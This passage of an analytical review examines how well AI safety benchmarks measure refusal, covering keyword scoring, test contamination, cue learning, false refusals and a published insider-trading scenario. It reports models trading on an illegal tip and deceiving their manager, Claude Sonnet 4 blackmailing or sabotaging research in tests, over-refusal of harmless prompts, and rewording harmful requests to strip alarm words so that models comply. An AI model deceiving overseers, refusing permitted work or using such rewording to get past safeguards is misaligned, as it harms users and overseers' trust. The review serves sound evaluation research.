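Wedd also contrasts Qwen3-8B with Qwen3.5, a newer model with 397 billion parameters, which fulfilled only 7.1% of a selection of the new prompts. This shows that a model can refuse them, but it gives little evidence of why Qwen3-8B didn't, because the two models differ in age, size and training. Wedd also did not test Qwen3.5 on AdvBench, so the results don't show whether it, too, refuses less often on the new prompts.

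Wedd picked these 28 prompts because Gemma 3 27B had fulfilled all of them, so the selection guaranteed Gemma's 100% score in the comparison. Qwen3-8B's 98.3% comes from the full set of 60 prompts, but Wedd describes the two Qwen results as coming from the same set.

### Problems with keyword scoring

Wedd reports that the keyword labels agreed with a language model's labels only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.10 and 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Wedd argues that this matters little when the same method scores one model's responses to both sets of prompts, because any bias should cancel out.

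That holds only if the method makes the same kinds of error, equally often, on both sets. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the prompts in each set. If the phrase list catches 95% of its refusals on AdvBench but only half on the robotics prompts, the measured refusal rates will be 76% and 40%, a 36-point gap even though the true rates are equal.

Keyword scoring could plausibly mistake safe responses for compliance here. A blunt request for malware tends to get a stock refusal, but a model responding to a scenario about a crane might say that the crane should stop, which is safe but contains no refusal phrase. Keyword scoring did err in Wedd's test of Qwen3.5, where 11 of the 28 responses were empty and the phrase list counted them all as compliance. Counting them as refusals instead lowered the compliance rate from 46.4% to 7.1%. Wedd could not tell whether the model or a separate filter had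 produced the empty responses.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, provide broader evidence that scoring errors do not reliably cancel out. They tested all 25 combinations of the prompt sets and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks on 13 models, including Qwen3-8B. For a typical model, the unsafe rate varied more when they changed the scoring method (a standard deviation of 15.5 points) than when they changed the prompts (9.9 points), though they call this result suggestive because they tested few models.

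The effect of the scorer also depended on the prompts. The average standard deviation across scorers was 19.7 points for one benchmark's prompts and 10.7 for another's. Scorers tended to agree more on prompts that asked for something specific. AdvBench fits that description better than Wedd's scenarios do. These scorers were all language models with written instructions, so a scorer that checks for a list of phrases could behave differently.

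Keyword errors may have affected Nemotron in particular. Failure First's *Our First AdvBench Results* reports that some of Nemotron's responses were missing spaces and that the project had already found one mislabelled response. A phrase list that looks for "I cannot" could miss "Icannot" and count a refusal as compliance. If that happened often, Nemotron's 43.3% compliance on AdvBench is too high, its real gap is larger and Qwen3-8B's excess is smaller. The project says a language model should grade the responses before anyone cites the figures.

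A language model's labels could be wrong too. Low agreement between two methods means that at least one of them is often wrong, but it doesn't show which one. The project also tested graders on 20 responses that were clear refusals or clear compliance. Failure First's *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong* calls the results "not reassuring".

### The more cautious companion report

The companion report that tested Nemotron on 15 other prompts compares AdvBench with the robotics prompts only for Trinity, because technical limits prevented the project from running Qwen3-8B on the new prompts. Its figures for Trinity match those in Wedd's main comparison, but its verdict on overfitting is "inconclusive". It argues that "sophistication gap" better describes the difference, since AdvBench's prompts are direct requests and the new ones are not. It says a proper test would need new prompts that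 are as direct as AdvBench's but have different harmful content.

Failure First attributes the gap to overfitting specific to Qwen3 in another summary, which does include Qwen3-8B's responses to the new prompts. The extra data made the gap larger but did not address the original concern, because the prompts still differed in style. Wedd acknowledges this in the preprint's limitations section and calls for the same direct-style test, but describes the gap in the introduction as strong evidence of overfitting to the benchmark.

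In the cautious report, Qwen3-8B fulfilled 2 of 60 AdvBench prompts, compared with 9 of 59 in the preprint, and one more response was unclear. The lower figure is closer to the 98.3% refusal rate that other researchers measured for the same model. It would make the gap about 95 points instead of 83, which appears to strengthen Wedd's case. But it also means two runs or scorings of one model on much the same prompts differed by 12 points.

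If the scoring is roughly right, Qwen3-8B's refusal of plain harmful requests did not extend to harmful robotics scenarios in Wedd's study. That matters for developers who plan to use such a model to control a machine. The study can't show whether AdvBench was in the model's training data, or whether Qwen3-8B would refuse new prompts as blunt as AdvBench's.

### The closest later study

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared old and new harmful prompts matched for both category and directness. The closest is *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which compares models' scores on new prompts with their scores on nine older safety tests. A language model writes the new prompts from a database of real incidents involving AI and automation. Two people checked 200 of the results, and they and the automated judge all agreed on 93.5% of them.

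The differences between models were much larger than on the old tests:

| Model | Safety rate on old tests | Safety rate on new prompts | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | −29.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% | −27.4 |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | −28.4 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.8% | 51.7% | −42.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | −37.6 |
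| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | +13.5 |

All of these models came out after AdvBench, and some kept their scores on new prompts while others lost more than 25 points. High scores on old tests can therefore be a better guide to some models than to others. The changes in score don't measure exposure, however, because Deniz and colleagues chose the new prompts partly for their difficulty. They first tried prompts on a few small models and discarded the ones that were too easy. They then ran the rest on a second group of models and favoured prompts on which the results differed, as well as prompts unlike any in the old tests. This selection makes the benchmark better at separating models, but measuring exposure would require new prompts that closely match the old ones.

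The old scores, too, measure more than refusal. Seven of the nine old tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. Deniz and colleagues explain that models that often refuse produce little output for those two tests to assess, and so score lower on them. Part of Qwen3.5-27B's apparent improvement could have come from dropping those two tests.

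Separating the two kinds of test changes the result. Deniz and colleagues compared the models' rankings on the old and new prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was −0.016 with all nine old tests but 0.670 with only the seven refusal tests, so models that refused more of the old prompts also tended to refuse more of the new ones. That would be surprising if models had merely memorized the old prompts, but models that react to alarming words could produce the same pattern if the new prompts also contain such words.

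Deniz and colleagues also sorted the new prompts into ten broad kinds of harm, such as illegal activity and cyber threats. They compared the ranking for each kind with the ranking from all nine old tests together, not with the ranking on old prompts about the same harm.

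## Alarm words and rephrased prompts

A model that has learned to react to alarming words or familiar phrasing could refuse old public prompts at a high rate even if developers never trained it on those prompts. Researchers have tested this explanation, called cue learning, by rewording harmful requests and by putting alarming words into harmless ones.

### Wording and repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

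In *Intent Laundering*, Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter pooled the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and listed the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. They left out very common words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create", then marked examples of expressions with openly negative meanings. Some of these, such as "steal", are negative in any setting, while others, such as "without getting caught", consist of neutral words but become incriminating in a harmful request.

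This method shows which phrases recur, but not how much alarming language a typical prompt contains. Golchin and Wetter don't report what share of prompts include a marked phrase, and they didn't run the same count on requests from real wrongdoers. They argue that even unskilled attackers avoid such wording because it sets off a model's safeguards. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They measured repetition by calculating the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of every pair of prompts in a set. The similarity is close to 1 when two prompts mean nearly the same thing. A prompt counted as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicated, compared with 6% in an equally large sample of GSM8K's mathematics problems. For HarmBench, the figure was 16%, compared with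 3.5% in a separate GSM8K sample. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were still duplicated.

The comparison with GSM8K is a little unfair, because a math problem usually has several sentences with their own names and numbers, while many AdvBench prompts are one-line commands that start with similar wording. But HarmBench also consists of harmful requests, and its much lower figure suggests that AdvBench is repetitive.

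When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207. If a model always responds to near-duplicates the same way, the margin of error on its AdvBench refusal rate is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be with 520 distinct prompts. Repetition also increases the effect of partial exposure, because training on a few dozen of these prompts would cover close variants of many others. Researchers who train a model on a random half of AdvBench and test it on the rest should therefore keep near-duplicates in the same half.

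When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording but kept the intent, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

The result is strong evidence of cue learning only if the new requests were as harmful as the originals and as easy to recognise as harmful. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses. The judge received a description of the original harmful purpose and had to rate a response as safer if it no longer served that purpose, which partly guards against rewrites that had become harmless. But the tested models saw only the rewritten request, and if its purpose was hard to see, a careful person might have answered it too. The rewriting also changed more than the vocabulary, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the missing alarm words.

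Both authors work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and could gain business if developers lost confidence in free public datasets. The finding would be more convincing if an independent team replicated it and had people check whether each new request was still recognisably harmful.

### The effect of a single word

Changing one word at a time gives a cleaner test. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters this way. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, they replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

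A similar replacement in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, much less than the 69- and 84-point changes in *Intent Laundering*. However, the models and prompts differed, and a single replacement can leave other alarm words in place. A quarter of the harmful prompts had no suitable synonym. Alarm words often also convey what the user wants, which limits how well any rewording can separate the two effects.

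Zhang and colleagues also added an unrelated alarming word to harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. In a test of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, they added its ten most alarming words to harmless prompts, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of those refusals, the response treated the added word as part of the request. The model may have misunderstood the request, which is a different fault from refusing because of the word alone.

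Models also differed in which words affected them. The team ranked 71,583 words by their effect on each model's internal activity, and Qwen3.5-4B's ranking correlated with the other models' rankings at between 0.36 and 0.76. A benchmark's vocabulary can therefore favour one model over another, and the team recommends controlling for it. They did not test whether safety tuning causes this sensitivity.

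*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words, and found that harm predicted refusal more strongly than wording did. However, all its harmful prompts came from AdvBench, so the models' familiarity with that set could have contributed to the result.

### Changes of style in SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each of SORRY-Bench's 440 base commands in several ordinary styles. The category and underlying request stayed the same, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of requests each model fulfilled.

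| Model | Base commands fulfilled | Questions | Slang | Misspellings | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +5 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | 0 | +15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +8 | +10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +1 | +10 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +12 | +17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | −2 | +13 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +2 | +16 |
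| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | −11 | 0 | +1 | +8 |

Changes of 1 or 2 points mean little, because one point is only about four responses and the models' responses vary at random. Phrasing the prompts as questions made a clear difference only for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which all fulfilled fewer of them.

Xie and colleagues don't explain why these styles affect models differently. One plausible reason is that the models started from different fulfillment rates. Mistral and OpenChat fulfilled about two thirds of the base commands, so their rates had more room to fall than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fulfilled few. This can't be the whole explanation, since Vicuna and Llama-3-70B both started at 35% and phrasing the commands as questions lowered only Vicuna's rate.

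The scoring may also have contributed. The judge compared every response with the original command, even when the model had received a question. Suppose the command was to write a fake restaurant review, and the question asked how someone might write one. A model that gave general advice would have answered the question, but the judge could count the response as a refusal because it contained no review. This would mostly lower the scores of models that usually comply.

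Slang raised GPT-4o's fulfillment rate by 12 points and lowered Mistral's by 11, possibly because the models differ in language ability. A stronger model can understand a slang request that contains none of the usual alarming words. A weaker one may misunderstand it and give a useless response, which the judge counts as a refusal. Mistral also fulfilled far fewer requests in Tamil and Malayalam, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with those languages.

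Technical terms raised fulfilment in all eight models, perhaps because they replace blunt words or make a request sound professional. Item memorization can't fully explain GPT-4o's increase. That version came out in May 2024, a month before SORRY-Bench, so it could have memorized only prompts from older datasets. Only 75 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts overlap by more than 80% with an older prompt, but GPT-4o fulfilled about 84 more requests when they used technical terms. The other models' increases are too small to support the same conclusion.

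### False refusals and safety tuning

*XSTest* (2023) uses harmless prompts to detect models that refuse because of particular words. It contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, such as questions containing words with more than one meaning. Another 200 questions are unsafe versions of these, changed as little as possible. For example, one pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a program, with killing a person. A model should refuse only the second, but one that reacts to the word "kill" refuses both. The unsafe versions also detect models that answer everything.

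*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces false refusals to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. Suppose a model is trained to refuse the prompt "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" It may learn to associate refusal with the fraud, but also with the harmless phrases "create a video" and "can you help me", which the paper calls refusal triggers.

To test the idea, they took a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused and fine-tuned it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. GPT-4o made each training prompt harmless while changing as little else as possible. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before tuning and 100% after tuning on harmful prompts alone. When training gave most of the weight to harmless examples, the model refused 71.4% of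 the harmless versions, but only 45.4% of looser versions that dropped some of the original details. This drop suggests that the model had learned to refuse wording similar to its training prompts.

The team then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One had about 22,000 general instructions, and the other had 248 examples built from the harmless versions of the harmful prompts.

| Result | Before tuning | With general examples | With matched examples |
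|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench harmful prompts fulfilled | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmful prompts fulfilled | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench harmless prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |

Xue and colleagues chose training data that did not overlap with these tests, so a model can reach near-perfect refusal rates without training on any test prompt. A model that refuses school mathematics problems is reacting to more than alarm words and is close to refusing everything. The matched examples almost eliminated these refusals, but the model still refused more than half of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which share topics with its harmful ones. Every false-refusal rate in this experiment remained higher than before tuning, although the team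 writes that its method brings false refusals below their original level. They identified refusals by keywords, so some labels may be wrong.

An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* links false refusals to particular words. The researchers trained every model on the same 256 harmful requests, with responses that mostly explained the harm without stating a refusal. They chose five words and trained a model for each, adding a refusal statement to the start of only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that word. They asked every model 50 harmless questions about each word.

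| Word | Questions answered, no refusal statements | Statements for this word | Statements for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For each word, the model with refusal statements for that word answered the fewest questions. If the five models were equally likely to come last each time, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. The harmful requests were identical in every version, so exposure to different prompts can't explain the pattern. The effects were modest, though. For its own word, each model answered 3 to 12 fewer questions out of 50 than the model without refusal statements, and part of the drop for "money" occurred whichever word the statements were for.

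The same study examined which word most influenced the start of a model's response to safe prompts from XSTest. For a model trained on refusal statements followed by explanations, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 of 79 prompts. For a model trained on explanations alone, the most influential word was never risky-sounding.

Released models vary widely in how often they make this mistake. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, together with harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts, Llama-3-8B 11.1% and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, 40.7%. Airavata also gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of the harmful prompts. On XSTest, they report false-refusal rates of 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Those percentages match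 19 and 2 refusals out of all 450 XSTest prompts, but only 250 of the prompts are safe, so the rates on safe prompts may be nearly twice as high.

Across the 21 models, the rate of false refusals and the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts had a correlation of −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one rate provides essentially no information about the other. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41.

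### Memorized prompts or learned cues

A model that fails to refuse reworded harmful requests could have memorized the originals or learned to react to their words, because rewording removes both the memorized text and the familiar cues. The results from *Intent Laundering* and SORRY-Bench's styles therefore can't separate the two explanations, but harmless prompts with alarming words can do so, as the earlier table of predictions showed. Memorizing AdvBench wouldn't make a model refuse a question about how to kill a Python process, so cue learning better explains a refusal.

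However, a model that rarely refuses harmless prompts may still fail to recognise harm when the wording changes. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarmingly worded prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, but it was also one of the ten models that fulfilled most of the harmful requests in *Intent Laundering* once they were rewritten without alarming words. It may refuse mainly when a request states its harmful purpose openly. That would be more than cue learning, but less than the category generalization a safety test should measure.

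The choice of harmless prompts also affects this judgement. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of a hard subset of OR-Bench in Zhang and colleagues' study, so Qwen2.5-7B might also refuse more often on harder harmless prompts. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers could have trained models to answer its safe questions. A low false-refusal rate would then partly reflect exposure.

Cue learning can raise scores on recycled prompts even if no test prompt was in the training data. A developer who writes private training examples about fraud, hacking and violence will probably use many of the same words that appear in AdvBench. The model learns to refuse prompts containing those words, which also appear in benchmarks that reuse AdvBench's prompts.

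Suppose that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests with alarming words and 40% of those without. If 95% of an old benchmark's prompts contain such words, its refusal rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.1%

If only 30% of real harmful requests contain them, the refusal rate in use is

0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 40% = 57.7%

The benchmark overstates the model's safety by about 38 percentage points even though the model had no exposure to the benchmark's prompts. Deleting every copy and paraphrase of those prompts from the training data would not reduce the error if the developer's other examples taught the model the same words.

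## A published test prompt that drew more violations

Prior exposure and cue learning would both make a model look safer on old prompts than on new ones. In January 2026 the Aithos Foundation, a research group, reported that some models looked less safe on an old prompt. Its paper, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026), compared a well-known insider-trading scenario with 200 rewordings of it. Meta's Llama 3.3 traded illegally in more than 85% of runs with the published text, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Henselmans and Libert suspect that training on the published scenario made newer models more likely to misbehave in it, which would mean that exposure can lower a safety score as well as raise it.

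### The scenario and its marker string

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, published the scenario in November 2023. A language model plays Alpha, an automated trader at WhiteStone, an invented firm in financial trouble. Analysis of public data supports holding shares in Linear Group. A colleague then passes on a tip that Linear will announce a merger, and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered trades based on it.

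Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, describes Apollo's demonstration of the scenario with GPT-4 at that month's AI summit in the UK. The model at first declined to trade on the grounds that it was too risky. After more messages about a coming downturn and how everyone was counting on the model, it bought the shares, then told its manager that it had used market information and internal discussion.

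Aithos counts a run as a violation if the model makes the trade instead of refusing, whether or not it lies about the trade afterwards. Unlike AdvBench prompts, which openly ask for something harmful, the colleague's message offers an opportunity that the model has to pass up.

Scheurer and colleagues released their data with a marker string, or canary string, a unique sequence of characters that publishers put in a file so that developers can find and remove any document containing it. The BIG-bench benchmark introduced the practice in 2022. It works only if developers filter for the string and copies of the data keep it. The filter would miss a news article that retells the scenario without the string, as Hogg's does.

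*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that can reproduce BIG-bench's marker string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Llama-3.1-405B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3, can too. Their training data must have included text containing the string, but that text may have been a discussion of the benchmark rather than the test itself. Google doesn't filter by marker strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says Google searches for the benchmark questions instead, which also catches copies without a marker. We therefore can't tell from the marker on the insider-trading data which models trained on the scenario.

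### Four patterns in 201 prompts

Henselmans and Libert made 50 versions much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each version and the original 100 times on every model, for a total of 20,100 runs per model. Their longer account, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes four patterns. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 share the last one.

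| Models | Much shorter versions | Published prompt | Versions of similar length | Much longer versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Lower | Typical for its length | Similar | Higher |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen 2 | Usually lower | High | High | Usually lower |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 31% | About 30% | Very low |
| Llama 3.3 | About 1% | Above 85% | Lower but very variable | Accounts conflict |

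According to one passage of the longer account, Llama 3.3 refused almost every much longer version of the prompt, but according to others, those versions drew many violations. The more detailed passages support the high violation rates. If those passages are right, Llama 3.3 partly resembles Llama 2, because violations become common once the prompt is long enough, but they also peak at the published text.

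Unpublished versions of similar length drew about as many violations from Qwen 3 as the published prompt did, so its results don't tie the violations to the exact published wording. Training on the original could also have affected responses to close rewordings, as happened with paraphrased mathematics problems in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments. But in that case, the peak doesn't show whether Qwen 3 was familiar with the text or was reacting as it would to any prompt of roughly that length and structure.

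Comparing one prompt with the average of 50 also doesn't show whether that prompt is unusual. A hundred runs measure Llama 3.3's violation rate on the published prompt to within about 7 percentage points, but we would also need to know how that rate ranks among its rates on the individual versions of similar length. Those rates varied widely, so some may have been just as high.

In an earlier Aithos study, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 77.3% of 300 runs with the published text. When the team changed only the firm's name, the rate fell to 43.0% for Meridian Partners and rose to 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. The 11-point rise is too large to be chance, and memory of the original text doesn't explain well why an altered text drew more violations.

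That study tested 36 altered versions. The published version drew more violations than the average in all four models that ever made the trade, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The team had expected fewer, because developers might have trained their models to behave well in such a famous scenario. It suggested that the published wording might contain subtle cues that the changes removed, or that the models might be imitating the behaviour described in the original paper. The January study was the follow-up.

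### Training dates

If exposure caused the peak, models whose training data end before November 2023 should not show it. Three developer documents give cut-off dates for four of the models: Meta's *Llama 2 7b* and *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

| Model | End of training data | Compared with publication | Peak at the published prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
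| Llama 2 | September 2022, with some tuning data to July 2023 | Before | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | Before | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 for pretraining | About a month after | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 16 months after | No violations at all |

Llama 2 can serve as a rough control for Llama 3.3 because it could not have been trained on the scenario. Only Llama 3.3, which could have been, responds more strongly to the scenario than to other prompts of the same length, which is consistent with prior exposure. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Llama 2 may have had trouble following a long scenario.

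Claude 3 Haiku, a second control, gave the opposite result. Henselmans and Libert accept that it should not have had access to the scenario, and suggest that the published prompt's length, structure and framing happen to be especially effective at drawing violations. That is plausible, but it would explain the peaks in Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 equally well, so the results don't require a separate cause for the newer models.

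Llama 3.3's pretraining data extend only about a month past publication, which left little time for copies to spread. Its tuning data could be more recent, since the model came out in December 2024. Meta mentions public instruction datasets and over 25 million synthetic examples but gives no end date. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, Meta has not disclosed the data for either stage, so outsiders can't search it for the scenario. Aithos also lists a cut-off after publication for Qwen 3, though some dates in its list are community estimates.

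Of the four models in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 had the most time to be exposed to the prompt, and it never made the trade. Henselmans and Libert conclude that it has learned the underlying rule. But Anthropic may have trained it on this scenario or similar ones, in which case its zero would overstate its safety, as critics of public prompts fear. However, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three other scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

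### Selection, length and pressure

Researchers who want to demonstrate a failure will usually publish a version of the prompt that produces it. If Apollo's team chose its wording this way, most rewordings would draw fewer violations even from models that had never seen the original, an effect called regression to the mean. The failure does seem to have depended on details. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) produced similar financial misconduct only after early attempts to replicate Apollo's result had failed. In their new scenario, the model plays a chief executive who can use customers' money to repay the company's debts. GPT-4o misused the money in 100% of baseline runs, so a prompt can draw very high violation rates without prior exposure.

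The prompt's length is hard to change without changing its substance. A much shorter version has to leave something out, perhaps the firm's financial trouble or the colleague's remark about getting caught. Scheurer and colleagues found that pressure to perform, instructions about breaking the law and the chance of detection all affected how often a model made the trade. A short version with less pressure would draw fewer violations for that reason alone. A much longer one might dilute the pressure or make the legal problem more obvious. Blind ratings like those used to match old and new prompts could rule out such differences, if they covered pressure, detail and how clearly the trade is illegal.

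Names can change the meaning too. One full rewrite in the earlier Aithos study calls the trading agent Gekko, the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The size of the effect also depends on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's responses. In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), Qwen's violation rate on the same scenario rose from about 3% at a temperature of 0 to about 25% at 0.5.

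Researchers could test whether exposure causes the peak by training one copy of an open model on the original paper and its transcripts, and another on unrelated text of the same length. If it does, the peak should appear or grow only in the first copy.

### How exposure could teach misbehaviour

Safety tuning trains models on harmful prompts paired with refusals, but a research paper about a model's failure may show the prompt followed by the illegal trade and the lie. Pretraining on such a paper would make a model more likely to continue the prompt that way. This is only a hypothesis about Aithos's results, but related experiments support parts of it.

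In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted secrets in fine-tuning data. Models often failed to recall a secret that appeared only in the input, even after many repetitions. When training required them to predict the secret from the surrounding text, they could become reliable at recalling it. By analogy, a model may learn little about a test prompt that appears only as input, though the response that follows can have a large effect.

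Something close to the proposed mechanism happened during the training of Claude Opus 4. The model's system card, a document on its testing, reports that about 150,000 public transcripts from an earlier study of AI deception had entered the pretraining data. An early version of the model sometimes repeated details from the study's invented setting, such as a chicken company called Jones Foods. Anthropic then trained the model on prompts from the study paired with responses based on the behaviour of an older, unaffected model, which removed most of the problem. So the same prompts had opposite effects depending on the responses paired with them. But Anthropic concluded that the transcripts very probably hadn't changed the model's behaviour more broadly. There may also be far fewer copies of the insider-trading scenario.

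In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues measured such an effect directly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and included invented documents about misbehaving AI systems as about 1% of the training text. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. With the added documents, the share of bad choices rose from 45% to 51% in scenarios that matched them and stayed at 40% in other scenarios. After ordinary safety tuning, the model trained on these documents misbehaved less than the one trained without them, although bad examples added late in pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misbehavior.

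This 6-point rise came from an average of almost 2,800 documents per scenario. It shows that models can learn some bad behaviour from descriptions of it, and that the effect can be narrow, as the Aithos account requires. However, the rise is much smaller than the 84-point difference between Llama 3.3's results on the published prompt and on much shorter ones. The comparison is also loose, because the documents described similar situations rather than reproducing one exact prompt.

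Kutasov and colleagues' results support the other half of the hypothesis. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like their test. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons. This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on their held-out measures. Exposure through good examples can therefore raise a safety score without an equal gain elsewhere. The original 22% can't be due to the published scenario, because Anthropic had pretrained the model before releasing the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the bad behaviour to fiction and other pretraining text about AI, which filled gaps left by safety training based mostly on chat.

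### One scenario and hundreds of one-line requests

The 20,100 runs per model all test variations of a single situation. They measure Llama 3.3's behaviour in that situation in detail but give only one example of how a model responds to a published test. If a model fulfilled one of AdvBench's 520 prompts 85% of the time and refused all the others, its overall refusal rate would still be above 99.8%.

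One-line requests also differ from the insider-trading scenario in what accompanies them in training data. Open tuning sets pair many public harmful prompts with refusals, as STAR-1's sources do, whereas the insider-trading scenario became known because a model failed it. Some short prompts circulate with harmful responses instead, and exposure to those could lower refusal rates. Short commands also lack most of the story and pressure that may drive violations in the trading scenario.

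If exposure does work in both directions, a benchmark's average could hide it. Suppose that exposure raises refusal by 10 points on 80 of 100 old prompts and lowers it by 40 points on the other 20. The average effect is

0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 40 = 0

The gap between old and fresh prompts would be zero even if the two sets were perfectly matched, although exposure had changed the model's behaviour on every old prompt. Testers would need to publish results for each prompt to reveal this pattern.

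## Hidden and newly generated test prompts

Testers can stop a model from training on their prompts by keeping the prompts secret or by writing new ones after its training ends. SORRY-Bench proposed a secret portion but left it for future work. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops benchmarks with companies and academics, has built a secret set of 12,000 prompts.

### The two halves of AILuminate

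*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons' test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. The test covers 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice on matters such as health and law. Three suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. Some prompts ask plainly for something harmful, while others add a misleading excuse, such as a claim that the user is an AI safety researcher.

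MLCommons had the suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as one test needed. It then drew two sets at random from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can use one, the practice set, to find and fix problems. The other, the official set, stays confidential, and MLCommons bases its published grades on it. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language.

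Matching new prompts to old ones by hand takes careful writing and rating, but randomly splitting one set of prompts produces comparable halves without that work. The two halves of AILuminate have the same authors, instructions and categories, and they differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If developers can train on only one half, a difference between a model's scores on the two halves is good evidence of exposure.

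Chance alone would also produce only small differences between the two scores. For a model that responds safely to 95% of all such prompts, the scores would usually differ by no more than about 2 percentage points in a single category and about half a point across all 12.

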